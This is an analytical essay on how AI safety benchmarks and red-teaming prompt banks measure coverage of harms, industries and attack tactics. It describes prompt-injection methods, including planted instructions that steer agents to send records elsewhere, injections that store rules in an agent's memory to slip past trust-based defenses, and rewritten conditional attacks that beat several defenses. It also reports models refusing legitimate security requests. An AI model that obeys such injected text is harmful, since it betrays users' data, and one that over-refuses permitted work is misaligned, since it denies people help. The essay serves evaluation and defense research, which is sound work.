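Even a long list includes only harms that its authors know about. Yu and colleagues tried to measure how much testing is limited to known harms by sorting their 210 benchmarks according to whether safety testers are aware of the risk each one targets and whether researchers already understand how the failure happens.

| Group | Aware of the risk | Understand it | Benchmarks | Example |
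|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | 170 | A fixed set of known attacks |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | 33 | An automated search for new attacks |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | 5 | Failures on data unlike the training data, which other fields have long studied |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | 2 | Herd behavior that appears only when several agents interact |

Two authors first tried the scheme on ten items and discussed their disagreements. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each classification. They describe the exact counts as indicative trends, which seems right, especially for the smallest groups. The line between the last two groups is hard to draw, because once a benchmark tests for a risk, somebody is aware of it. The main result doesn't depend on that line. The 170 benchmarks test known risks with predetermined triggers, the 33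 mostly look for new examples of risks that people already understand, and only seven go further.

Few benchmarks warn readers about this. Seventy-two (34%) specify the risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues write that these benchmarks specify the risks they "uncover", which could also mean "reveal", but a description of their coding scheme refers to risks "not covered", which suggests they mean omitted risks.

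Yu and colleagues argue that this pattern creates blind spots. Developers improve their models against the risks in the benchmarks, the scores rise, and people take them as evidence of general safety, while risks outside the benchmarks get no attention. They recommend that publishers document what they exclude and spend more on open-ended methods, such as automated searches, tests written by models, and portals where outsiders can submit new failures.

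The argument is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it, because they show only where benchmark makers have looked and not how models behave elsewhere. Yu and colleagues claim that systems prepared for expected risks remain vulnerable to unexpected ones, and they cite Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan*, a general book about rare events. The credit decisions in AIR-Bench are more direct evidence, because three carefully made benchmarks had the same gap and most models did badly in it. But that gap was found with another fixed list, so the example supports writing better lists at least as much as it supports moving beyond them.

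Fixed lists also let other people repeat a test, which open-ended testing does not. If a model fails 4% of a set of prompts in March and its successor fails 7% of the same prompts in June, the developer has reason to suspect that something got worse. If the list and prompts changed in between, the cause could be either the model or the test. Ghosh and colleagues argue similarly that common protocols let organizations set a baseline and track changes from it. An auditor can also compare a fixed list with the bank row by row. An open-ended search can find a failure nobody expected, but when it finds nothing, there is no agreed total against which to measure how much it covered.

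Yu and colleagues accept much of this. They want publishers to record the exact version of every judge, scoring rule and standing instruction so that others can reproduce the results. They mainly object that publishers treat the list as finished. They applied their 37-item checklist to AIR 2024 and found that it fully met seven items, partly met 15 and did not meet 15. It did well at comparing its coverage with that of earlier benchmarks. But it had no established way for outsiders to contribute prompts or for testers to keep searching for new risks, so even its list of 314 categories can become out of date.

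Publishers can give both sides most of what they want by releasing numbered versions of their lists. They would keep one version fixed for a stated period, run open-ended tests alongside it, and add what they find to the next version. However, an honest update makes the bank look worse. A bank that covers 40 of 45 categories scores 89%, but the same bank scores 80% once the publisher adds five newly discovered harms to the list. Buyers who compare only the headline percentage would then favor a publisher that had stopped looking for new harms. Reporting both figures for one release would show why the score fell.

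## Coverage across industries

A prompt bank can cover every entry on a general hazard list and still contain nothing about insider trading or a patient's test results. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, argue that most red-teaming benchmarks don't account for industry and so miss harmful requests that sound like legitimate professional work. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (2025) cites earlier research to the same effect. Both papers introduce their own finance tests, which is a reason to criticize existing ones, but the point is easy to check against a hazard list. AILuminate, for example, would presumably put insider trading under nonviolent crimes, together with labor trafficking and hacking, so a bank could cover that category without any prompts on insider trading.

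### What differs between industries

Some rules exist in only one industry, so people writing a prompt bank for another, such as online shops, would have no reason to test them. In the United States, for example, anyone may give legal information, but only lawyers may give legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tests this boundary with a benchmark based on 65 court cases. It finds that popular chatbots increasingly do work that courts reserve for lawyers, and that they recommend seeing a lawyer less often than before.

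The people affected also differ. *MedRiskEval* (2025) separates patient safety from clinician safety, since a dosage table that helps a nurse could endanger someone treating themselves at home. In immigration law, *Auditing Chatbots* found muddled advice, including mistakes that could make migrants more visible to officials seeking to deport them.

The data a system can access and the actions it can take determine how much damage a failure can do. A privacy violation on a social network might be a post with someone's address, whereas an assistant in a human resources department may be able to open everyone's salary and sick-leave records. *JevBreak* (2026) tests attacks that add text to a record to steer a model's decision about it. In its legal tasks, a successful attack can keep a restrictive contract clause from reaching a lawyer, while in its sales task, it puts a company in the wrong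 industry category.

Finally, the right answer in one industry can be a failure in another. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized competition in defending computer systems. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, and every refusal denied help to a legitimate user. In finance, Dimino and colleagues' scoring system gives credit for a refusal only if it comes with lawful guidance.

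### Three meanings of "covers healthcare"

A publisher who says that a bank covers healthcare could mean any of three things.

| Meaning | Example of a test | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital vocabulary | Someone claiming to be a hospital billing clerk asks for a scam email | The system will help with a scam in this setting |
| A healthcare rule | A doctor asks for a way to keep a test result from a patient | The system will help someone break a specific professional duty |
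| A clinical workflow | An agent preparing discharge papers reads a file with a planted instruction to send records elsewhere | The system can misuse the access that a hospital gives it |

Industry vocabulary is the easiest part of an industry-specific prompt to add. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) put a persona description in front of each generated prompt to make the prompts more varied. They did not claim to cover industries, but a publisher could use the same method to set each of 1,000 seed prompts in 20 industries and advertise 20,000 industry-specific prompts, without anyone reading the rules that apply in those industries, such as healthcare rules.

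Rule-based prompts require that reading, and workflow tests also require realistic files, tools and permissions. These make a workflow test more informative about one product, but a dozen workflows could leave most of an industry's rules untested. Workflow tests also need not involve misuse. *PLawBench* (2026) measures how well models do legal work, using 850 questions in 13 legal scenarios and about 12,500 scoring criteria. A company could truthfully say it had tested its model on legal workflows without trying any attacks.

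### From rules to prompts: Poly-Guard

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt covered here to derive prompts from industry rules. It tests guardrail models, or detectors, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe so that a product can block unsafe text. The paper reports more than 150 policy documents, 400 risk categories, 1,000 rules and 100,000 test items in eight domains.

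A program first finds policy documents on the web and follows their tables of contents and links. A language model then lists every prohibited action in each document. In a second pass, it splits rules that contain several prohibitions, merges those that overlap, and groups the results into risk categories. For finance and law, the model reads the documents two pages at a time.

Next, a model with weak safeguards writes content that breaks each rule. Kang and colleagues use another instruction to generate a safe version of each unsafe item, with as few changes as possible, so that a detector can't succeed by reacting to alarming words. The method differs for finance and law, where each rule gets five malicious and five harmless requests. A model rewrites the malicious ones to sound well-intentioned. The researchers then collect responses to all the requests, drop the refusals, and add the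 remaining exchanges to the bank as conversations.

The table gives the counts for each domain and the results of two of the 19 detectors. F1 combines the share of unsafe items that the detector flags with the share of flagged items that are unsafe. A perfect score is 100. Where the paper divides a domain into parts, the table gives the lowest and highest scores as a range.

| Domain | Rules | Test items | F1, Granite Guardian (3B) | F1, LlamaGuard 4 |
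|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Social media | 695 | 84,412 | 70.5–71.9 | 62.1–65.9 |
| Human resources | 233 | 13,828 | 78.7–80.1 | 36.3–39.9 |
| Finance | 706 | 12,854 | 90.4 | 58.5 |
| Education | 150 | 9,270 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| General regulation | 153 | 8,600 | 67.9–78.2 | 5.3–6.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 685 | 8,189 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| Law | 200 | 3,658 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
| Code generation | 239 | 1,790 | 63.8 | 39.0 |

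The counts add up to 3,061 rules and 142,601 items, well above the headline totals. The eight domains do not include healthcare. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

LlamaGuard 4 does well on cybersecurity but misses nearly all violations in the general regulation domain, which consists of European Union rules on AI and data protection. A single score for the whole bank could hide this, because 59% of the items fall under social media.

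The domain names are broader than the documents behind the rules. The human resources rules come from ten technology companies, so they may barely cover factories or hospital wards. In code generation, 204 of the 239 rules pair one of 12 uses, such as hiring, with one of 17 characteristics, such as age. The finance rules come from five reports by regulators and research bodies, mostly about AI in finance, rather than from financial regulations.

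The finance instructions also told the model to look only for malicious uses and to skip routine compliance, such as disclosures about whether a product suits the client. The resulting rules therefore cover users who want to commit fraud or launder money, but not a customer who asks in good faith where to put their retirement savings and gets a far too risky recommendation. The second kind of failure may be more common for a company that offers a chatbot to its customers.

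An item is labeled unsafe if the instruction used to create it asked for a violation. Kang and colleagues describe how they built the bank but mention no step in which people check the labels. This is a concern because the rewriting step could accidentally make a request harmless without changing its "unsafe" label. A detector that correctly let that request through would lose points.

### Banks that practitioners wrote or checked

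In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) had experts check every prompt. Their bank covers finance, law and medicine, with rules taken from the professional codes of the CFA Institute (for investment professionals), the American Bar Association and the American Medical Association. Models generated 1,000 candidate prompts in each field, one rule at a time, and annotators matched each prompt to the clause it would violate. Three experts in the field then reviewed each prompt, and Hui and colleagues kept it only if all three agreed that it was a clear violation. That left 911 prompts in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine, or 2,635 in total.

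The annotation cost more than $18,000, or about $7 for each prompt kept. At that rate, reviewing all of Poly-Guard would cost nearly $1 million, which helps explain why large prompt banks often rely on automatic labels.

Requiring unanimity gives the labels more authority but removes the cases on which professionals disagree. These cases are probably common in practice, and they are where a model most needs good judgment. The bank contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Hui and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with harmless requests and found no clear increase in wrongful refusals.

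Each of 19 models answered every prompt three times. Several models specialized in law or finance had the worst safety scores, and some treated an unethical request as a client's problem to solve. This is a good reason to test the specialized product and not just the general model it came from. It is weaker evidence that specialization causes the problem, because many of the specialized models were small and came from developers who had done less safety training. All 19 models are also old by now.

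Dimino and colleagues, of the AI company Domyn, built FinRedTeamBench, a finance-only set of 989 prompts in seven risk areas. Financial experts wrote the seed prompts, and a language model expanded them using templates based on regulations, supervisory guidance and past cases of misconduct. The total includes both seeds and expansions, so it is a poor measure of how many separate ideas the experts contributed.

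Three AI judges label each response, which counts as harmful if at least two label it harmful. The judges also rate severity, and a high-severity disclosure weighs three times as much as a low-severity one. This weighting suits an industry where a working plan for tax evasion is a much worse failure than a vague remark about it. The score also reduces the penalty when a harmful response includes a legal or ethical disclaimer. That is harder to defend, since a disclaimer doesn't make a working plan less useful to a criminal.

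*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes most red teaming in medicine as confined to isolated areas or based on small sets of prompts. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) used a larger set of about 10,000 adversarial medical queries in Chinese, but its developers trained their model on these queries, so they can't be used to test it independently. In the same project, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks over two months, but 47% of the physicians were first- or second-year residents. A claim that physicians reviewed a prompt bank should therefore include their level of seniority.

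### Attacks inside a working day

Workflow tests start from a realistic job for an agent. One example is *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, an AI security vendor that benefits if customers think agents are vulnerable. It takes tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and inserts attacks modeled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers have found. In one kind of task, an agent analyzes a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware.

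Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the first 21 models that PromptArmor tested. The current leaderboard lists 22 models, with success rates from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The rate is 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but they don't show how often attacks would succeed against an ordinary company's agents, because PromptArmor set out to build attacks that work on the best models and advertises its high success rates.

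The benchmark also seems too small to support many conclusions about individual industries. PromptArmor ran each case five times, and all 22 published rates are consistent with 210 attempts per model. That would mean 42 cases, or six per industry if they were spread evenly over seven industries. The published margin of error for a model with a 50% rate is 7.1 percentage points, close to what 210 independent attempts would give. If the five runs of a case nearly always had the same outcome, the margin would be about 15 points.

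### Tracing each rule to its prompts

A buyer can check a claim of rule-based coverage with a table that has one row for each rule in the industry's own documents. This invented example is for a hospital's assistant.

| Rule | Seeds that break it | Allowed seeds close to it | Workflow tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Show records only to people entitled to see them | 34 | 12 | 4 |
| Give patients their test results | 11 | 0 | 0 |
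| Change a prescription only with a clinician's approval | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Direct emergencies to urgent care | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four rules have at least ten seeds that break them, so C(10) is 50%. Two-thirds of those seeds concern access to records, and nothing tests how the assistant handles an emergency. The third column matters because an assistant that refuses every question about test results would pass the second row while being useless to patients. Rules that can't be tested with a prompt, such as those about staff qualifications, should stay in the table with a note explaining why they can't be tested. Otherwise, the publisher could quietly drop any rule that was hard to test.

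Each row should also name the clause, its version and the person who matched the prompts to it. Hui and colleagues come close to this, since they record the clause each prompt violates and publish the list of clauses. They say they adopted the complete codes, but their legal list omits Rules 3.3 and 3.4. These rules require honesty toward the court and fairness to the opposing side, and they prohibit offering false evidence and hiding real evidence. A checker should begin with the official document rather than the bank, because someone who checked only the listed rules would not notice the gap.

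Measured coverage also depends on how detailed the official code is. The medical code has nine broad principles, averaging 93 prompts each, while the investment code has 22 standards, averaging 41. A claim to cover every principle is therefore weaker in medicine, where one principle can include many different duties.

### Swapping the industry

A tester can check whether hospital vocabulary adds anything to a test by changing a seed prompt's industry while keeping its harm and attack tactic the same. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels harm, industry and attack type separately, which makes such pairs of prompts easier to build.

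Some attacks carry over between industries, and others may not. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, another vendor's account, sorts successful attacks into ten clusters. Four worked in unrelated jobs. For example, a false claim of prior approval worked against both an agent that approved expenses and one that reordered industrial supplies. The other six were each concentrated in a single scenario.

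Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested 100 attack scripts across ten kinds of customer service. Success depended heavily on the kind of service, and airline support was the easiest to compromise. Each service had its own scenario and instructions, so the difference could come from the industry, the scenario, the instructions or, if it varied, the wording of the attacks. Poly-Guard's results have the same problem, because the finance and social media items differ in how they were written as well as in their subject.

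A paired comparison changes one factor and keeps the rest of the prompt the same, so other differences between prompts can't explain the result. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) used this design to test the effect of conversation history, not industry. It sent the same 50 cybersecurity requests to eight models, once after a conversation in which the assistant had refused other requests and once after one in which it had accepted them. The models complied 57.8% of the time after refusals and 81.0% after acceptances. In 106 of the 400 pairs, the model complied only after acceptances, and in 13 it complied only after refusals. Random variation between runs should produce roughly equal numbers in both directions.

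The same arithmetic can be used when a tester changes the industry in a prompt. Suppose a tester sends 100 seed prompts, each in a banking version and a hospital version. Eighteen succeed only in the banking version, and six succeed only in the hospital version. The tester then sends the banking versions again to measure how much results vary between identical runs. Nine succeed only the first time, and eight succeed only the second time.

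| Comparison | Succeeded only in the first | Succeeded only in the second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking, then hospital | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Banking, then banking again | 9 | 8 | 17 |

Most of the changed verdicts could be noise, but if the industry made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. The tester should also compare the number of changed verdicts, because the overall rates could be equal even if some requests work better in banking and others in a hospital.

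If changing a prompt's industry also introduces an alarming word, that word could affect the model's response regardless of the industry. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. Writing several versions of a prompt for each industry would help to separate the effect of the wording from that of the industry.

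If a system's results barely change when many seed prompts are moved from a shoe shop to a hospital, the publisher has little reason to count the hospital versions as extra coverage for that system. This would not apply to prompts that test rules found only in healthcare, such as a request to hide a test result from a patient, because there are no shoe-shop versions to compare them with.

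## Coverage of attack tactics and their combinations

A prompt bank can cover the right harms in the right industries and still test only one way of asking. If every request for a patient's records is written in plain words, a tester doesn't learn how the system responds when the same request is placed inside a story or written in code. Publishers therefore also count attack tactics. These counts are even harder to compare than counts of harms, because laws and company policies list forbidden uses but rarely ways of getting past a refusal.

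### Where tactic lists come from

Panels of security experts wrote the best-known lists. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 list covers jailbreaks under its single entry for prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has many more entries, but its "tactics" are an attacker's goals at different stages of an operation, such as gathering information about the target. It lists all forms of jailbreaking as a single technique.

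Such lists help a company organize its defenses, but they are a poor basis for measuring tactic coverage. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the OWASP list, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several others while designing a tactic list for MLCommons, as described in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They judged risk-based categories too coarse for building tests, because an encoded request and a role-play prompt can fall under the same label. A publisher whose bank has a single role-play prompt could then truthfully say that it covers that label.

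Collecting attacks from practice or from research produces much longer lists. WildTeaming, a 2024 project, extracted tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots and grouped similar ones into thousands of clusters. Iyer and colleagues had a language model extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 research papers. They then merged mentions of the same attack and sorted the resulting 2,521 attacks into 507 types. Only 2.1% of the attacks had a name that exactly matched a type. For 95.2%, a language model had to choose the type from the attack's meaning. The team had added 106 of the 507 types by reasoning about possible threats, and no paper in the collection mentioned them.

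MLCommons now groups jailbreaks by how the prompt manipulates the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists four families, eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms. Each attack belongs to exactly one mechanism, so a publisher can't count it under several. This rule leaves no place for prompts that combine tactics when none clearly dominates, though attackers can combine as many as they like.

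### When fifty tactics are eight

The number of jailbreak tactics depends on the list and the level of classification. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) divided them into three classes and nine subclasses for the first version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The later MLCommons list has 4, 8 or 17, depending on the level, and Iyer and colleagues list 316 types of jailbreak.

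Suppose a publisher advertises 50 tactics. The table sorts this invented set into the eight categories of the MLCommons list.

| Advertised tactics | Number | MLCommons category |
|---|---:|---|
| Text encodings | 20 | Encoding and Unicode tricks |
| Characters for the model to play | 15 | Role-play and templates |
| Output formats | 10 | Wrappers and schemas |
| Commands to ignore the rules | 5 | Direct override patterns |

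The 50 tactics fill only four of the eight categories. Even if the publisher had spread them over all eight, they would count as only eight kinds of tactic. The extra tactics have some value, since a model may decode one encoding and not another. But a twentieth encoding probably adds less than a first prompt in one of the four empty categories.

Adding up the attack counts from several benchmarks doesn't give the number of distinct attacks, because the same attack can appear in more than one benchmark. Goel and colleagues list five benchmarks that use 11, 13, 17, 18 and 19 attacks, for a total of 78, but at least four of the five include the same optimization-based attack, which Iyer and colleagues found under 29 names.

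Even with an agreed list, people can disagree about where an attack belongs. Two annotators independently placed 115 attacks in Iyer and colleagues' grid of attacker aims and techniques, and chose the same cell for 86% of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks, its labels matched the original aim for 94.5% of them but the full cell for only 80.5%, mostly because techniques are harder to tell apart. If a cell holds only one or two attacks, one disputed label can change whether the cell counts as covered.

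### Nine properties of a prompt injection

A list that gives each attack one label can also miss differences that determine whether a defense works. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each prompt injection by nine properties, each with two possible values. The paper includes a property only if no other property fully captures it and changing its value affects which defenses can work or what information those defenses need.

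| Property | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | Untrusted by the system | Trusted by the system |
| 2. Fragmentation | In one piece | Split across several inputs |
| 3. Visibility | Visible to the user | Hidden from the user |
| 4. Readability | Readable as it stands | Needs decoding or translation |
| 5. Condition | Applies unconditionally | Applies only if a condition holds |
| 6. Agent's state | No lasting change | Lasting change, such as a stored memory |
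| 7. Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to the user's task |
| 8. Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of its actions or answers |
| 9. User's task | Disrupted | Completed as well |

The sixth property shows why these distinctions matter. Some defenses limit how an agent can act on text from untrusted sources, which can stop a one-time instruction in an email. But if the email gets the agent to store a rule in its memory, the agent may later treat that rule as trusted, and the defense then no longer applies.

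Several labels depend on more than the injected text. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an attack if the user wanted a summary of the document, but it has done its job if the user told it to follow the document's instructions. To support these labels, a bank has to record the user's task and the relevant facts about the system along with the injected text.

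Chang and colleagues labeled the tests in nine benchmarks for nine properties and checked which values occur together in at least one test. The properties form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 144 combinations. Nineteen of these (13.2%) did not occur in any test.

Most of the gaps involve values in the table's last column, which tend to require a more elaborate attack or a system with particular capabilities. Of the 36 combinations that pair two such values, 15 (41.7%) had no test, compared with four of the other 108 (3.7%). Most benchmarks use visible, readable, unconditional instructions that arrive in one piece and don't change the agent's memory. Hidden, split or conditional instructions and changes to memory appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them, so they are seldom tested together. A developer who runs only one or two of the nine benchmarks will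 probably leave far more than 19 combinations untested.

Dataset size made little difference to the count. LLMail-Inject, the email-assistant competition, has 208,095 unique samples, but Chang and colleagues labeled it through its four scenarios, which set the attacker's goal and the intended effect, so it contributes at most four sets of labels. This fairly shows how narrow the competition's design was, but it may understate what the entrants did, because they chose their own wording and some entries may be encoded or conditional in ways that the scenario labels miss. Labeling a random sample of entries would show whether any fill the 19 gaps.

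Other choices also make the count approximate. AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents, doesn't specify whether the system trusts the source of an injection, so Chang and colleagues marked that property as unknown. They also treated encoded instructions differently because a tester can easily encode an existing attack. If they counted those combinations as covered for that reason, the benchmarks as published have more than 19 gaps.

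The same team labeled six documented attacks on real products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding agent Devin. By those labels, the six attacks contain 108 of the 144 combinations (75%), while the nine benchmarks, with hundreds of thousands of samples, contain 87%. The researchers picked the six for their differences, so they aren't typical attacks, but the comparison shows that a few tests can reach a high pairwise figure.

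### Labels assigned by models

Labeling every attack by hand is slow, so Chang and colleagues tested whether models could do it. They compared labels from four OpenAI models with human labels on 1,049 cases. Of these, 949 came from AgentDojo, 95 from a public attack competition called IPIArena, and five from Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory.

Simple rules for fragmentation and readability matched the human labels every time. The researchers left out the source property and had the models judge the other six when a case gave enough information. The newer models were generally better than GPT-5.4-mini at deciding whether an attack was related to the user's task and whether it let that task finish. More expensive models weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-5.6-Luna, which labeled the whole set for $0.91, was about as accurate as the more expensive GPT-5.6-Terra.

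Some disagreements were about definitions. Under the labeling rules, booking a hotel and booking a flight are different topics, but a travel company might reasonably treat them as one. In another case, an injected instruction applied only if 0 − 1 equaled −1. GPT-5.6-Luna labeled it conditional, but under the rules, an instruction whose condition is already true counts as unconditional.

Accuracy can also be misleading when nearly all cases share a label. If 95% of the attacks in a set were unconditional, a model that always answered "unconditional" would score 95% without finding any conditional attacks. The models' accuracy on this property varied for Trojan Hippo, which focuses on conditional attacks, but five cases are too few to measure that accuracy. Anyone who uses automatic labels to look for rare combinations needs to know how often the models recognize the rare values, which overall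 accuracy does not show.

### Forty rewritten attacks

Chang and colleagues also used the nine properties to generate new tests. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite, which simulates office work, with a randomly drawn attack. GPT-5.6-Terra then rewrote each case so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's task, and meant to change only content. The labeling program accepted 35 of the rewrites on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

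The team ran the original and rewritten cases against GPT-5.6-Luna, first without an added defense and then with each of four defenses. It also tested SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. None of the original attacks succeeded in any of these setups.

| Setup | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| No added defense | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted data | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
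| MELON, which checks how the agent acts when the user's task is masked | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| DeBERTa, a small model that detects injections | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| SecAlign-70B | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

The new cases also showed differences between defenses that looked equally safe. DeBERTa and PromptArmor let through the same number of rewritten attacks, but the agent completed 40% of users' tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. CaMeL stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of users' tasks with it.

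The rise from 0% to 17.5% without an added defense is unlikely to be due to chance. In seven of the 40 pairs, only the rewritten attack succeeded, and there were no pairs in which only the original did. If the two versions worked equally well, a split that uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

The cause of the rise is less clear. The rewriting could change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the criterion for success as well as the three properties. Getting an agent to add a line to its answer may be easier than getting it to email files to a stranger. Chang and colleagues describe the shifts as comparisons, not as effects of the labels. They had also chosen GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it resisted every original attack, so its rate could only stay the same or rise. But the rate also rose for two older models, from 5% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o mini.

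The researchers don't say whether the combination they added includes any of the 19 that the benchmarks lacked. So the experiment is good evidence that a perfect score on 40 AgentDojo cases can hide weaknesses, but weaker evidence that adding the missing 19 would expose them. A stronger test would change one property at a time, keep the task and the attacker's goal the same, and repeat each run.

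### Every pair in six tests

If every combination is possible, six tests can fill all the gaps by covering all 144 combinations. The first test is all zeros. Each property then has a 1 in exactly three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each property. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, which is enough for nine properties.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
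|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To see why this works, take any two properties:

- Test A has both at 0.
- Each property has a 1 in three of the five tests from B to F. Since 3 + 3 is more than 5, the two sets share at least one test, and that test has both properties at 1.
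- The two sets are different but equally large, so each contains a test that the other lacks. One of those tests has the values 1 and 0, and the other has 0 and 1.

Software testers call a table like this a covering array. A covering array CA(N; t, k, v) has N tests of k properties with v values each, and for any t of the properties, every combination of values appears in at least one test. The table above is a CA(6; 2, 9, 2).

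NIST has long promoted covering arrays for testing ordinary software. Richard Kuhn and other NIST researchers studied failures in medical devices, web software and other programs, and found that one or two conditions triggered most of them and that none needed more than six. If failures depend on so few conditions, testers can find most of them without trying every configuration. But generative AI systems may not follow this pattern, and they can respond differently to the same input on different runs.

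Six tests would still be a weak evaluation of an AI agent. Three properties with two possible values each have eight combinations, so six tests must miss at least two combinations for every set of three properties. The tests in the table cover 462 of the 672 three-way combinations, or 69%. Twelve well-chosen tests could cover all 672, but they would include only 2% of the 512 complete configurations.

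Some pairs also get only one attempt, which can easily miss a weakness. Only test C, for example, combines a trusted source with an attack that lets the user's task finish.

One property can also prevent a test from revealing anything about the others. The injected instruction in test B has six unusual properties, one of which is that it is encoded. If the model can't decode it, the attack fails and the tester learns nothing about how the system handles hidden or conditional instructions, although those combinations count as covered in the array. If the attack succeeds, the tester can't tell which of the six properties mattered. All six tests could also use the same user task and attacker's goal, in wording that never adapts to the system's responses.

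Covering arrays are more useful for planning a large bank. The earlier example of 40 hazard categories, 25 attack tactics and 10 domains has 10,000 cells, but 1,000 seeds can cover every pair of labels. The publisher can write one seed for each combination of hazard and tactic and rotate through the domains, giving hazard i with tactic j the domain numbered (i + j) mod 10. Every hazard and every tactic then appears in all ten domains. No plan could use fewer seeds, because there are 1,000 combinations of hazard and tactic and each seed covers only one. An accurate summary would report both 100% coverage of pairs and 10% coverage of cells.

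Some combinations are impossible and don't belong on the target list. For example, an agent without memory can't store a malicious rule. Publishers should remove such combinations and explain why, but it is easy to remove too many. Iyer and colleagues left five cells of their grid without any attack type. One of the five is stealing information through instructions planted in outside material, yet they say in the same paper that two benchmarks test this.

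### The AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark uses a simpler design, which applies every tactic to every seed. For version 0.5, in October 2025, Goel and colleagues sent 1,200 AILuminate prompts to 39 open-weight text models. They sent each prompt unchanged, and then again in a version transformed by each tactic. The same judge classified all the responses, and the main result is the difference between two rates:

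resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain prompts − share of safe responses under attack

On average, the share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack.

Applying every tactic to every seed ensures that no tactic is tested on easier requests than another and that every chosen hazard is paired with every chosen tactic. But the team chose tactics from only two of its three classes. Version 0.5 used templates, such as fictional scenarios, and encodings, which include translation. It left out attacks that use a search procedure to optimize the prompt.

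The choice of tactics also affects the headline figure, which is an average that weights every tactic equally. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics had a large effect and the weakest had almost none. If they had doubled the number of tactics by adding ones with no effect, the average gap would have fallen from 19.8 points to 9.9 for the same models.

Version 1.0 followed in October 2026. Maple and colleagues used 264 seeds, 24 for each of 11 hazards, with 12 attacks and eight open-weight models. They left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the judge. With the other 11 attacks, the share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed after version 0.5, so this result doesn't show that models have become safer since then.

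Results again varied widely by tactic. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. The rates for encodings, direct commands to override the rules, and small changes to the wording ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. The gap would have been nearly 25 points in a benchmark with only role-play and template attacks, and about one point in a benchmark with only the weakest of these categories.

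Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected the attacks or failed to understand them, or that the judge may have misclassified the responses. Their data don't show which explanation is right, so a low rate of unsafe responses doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognized the attack.

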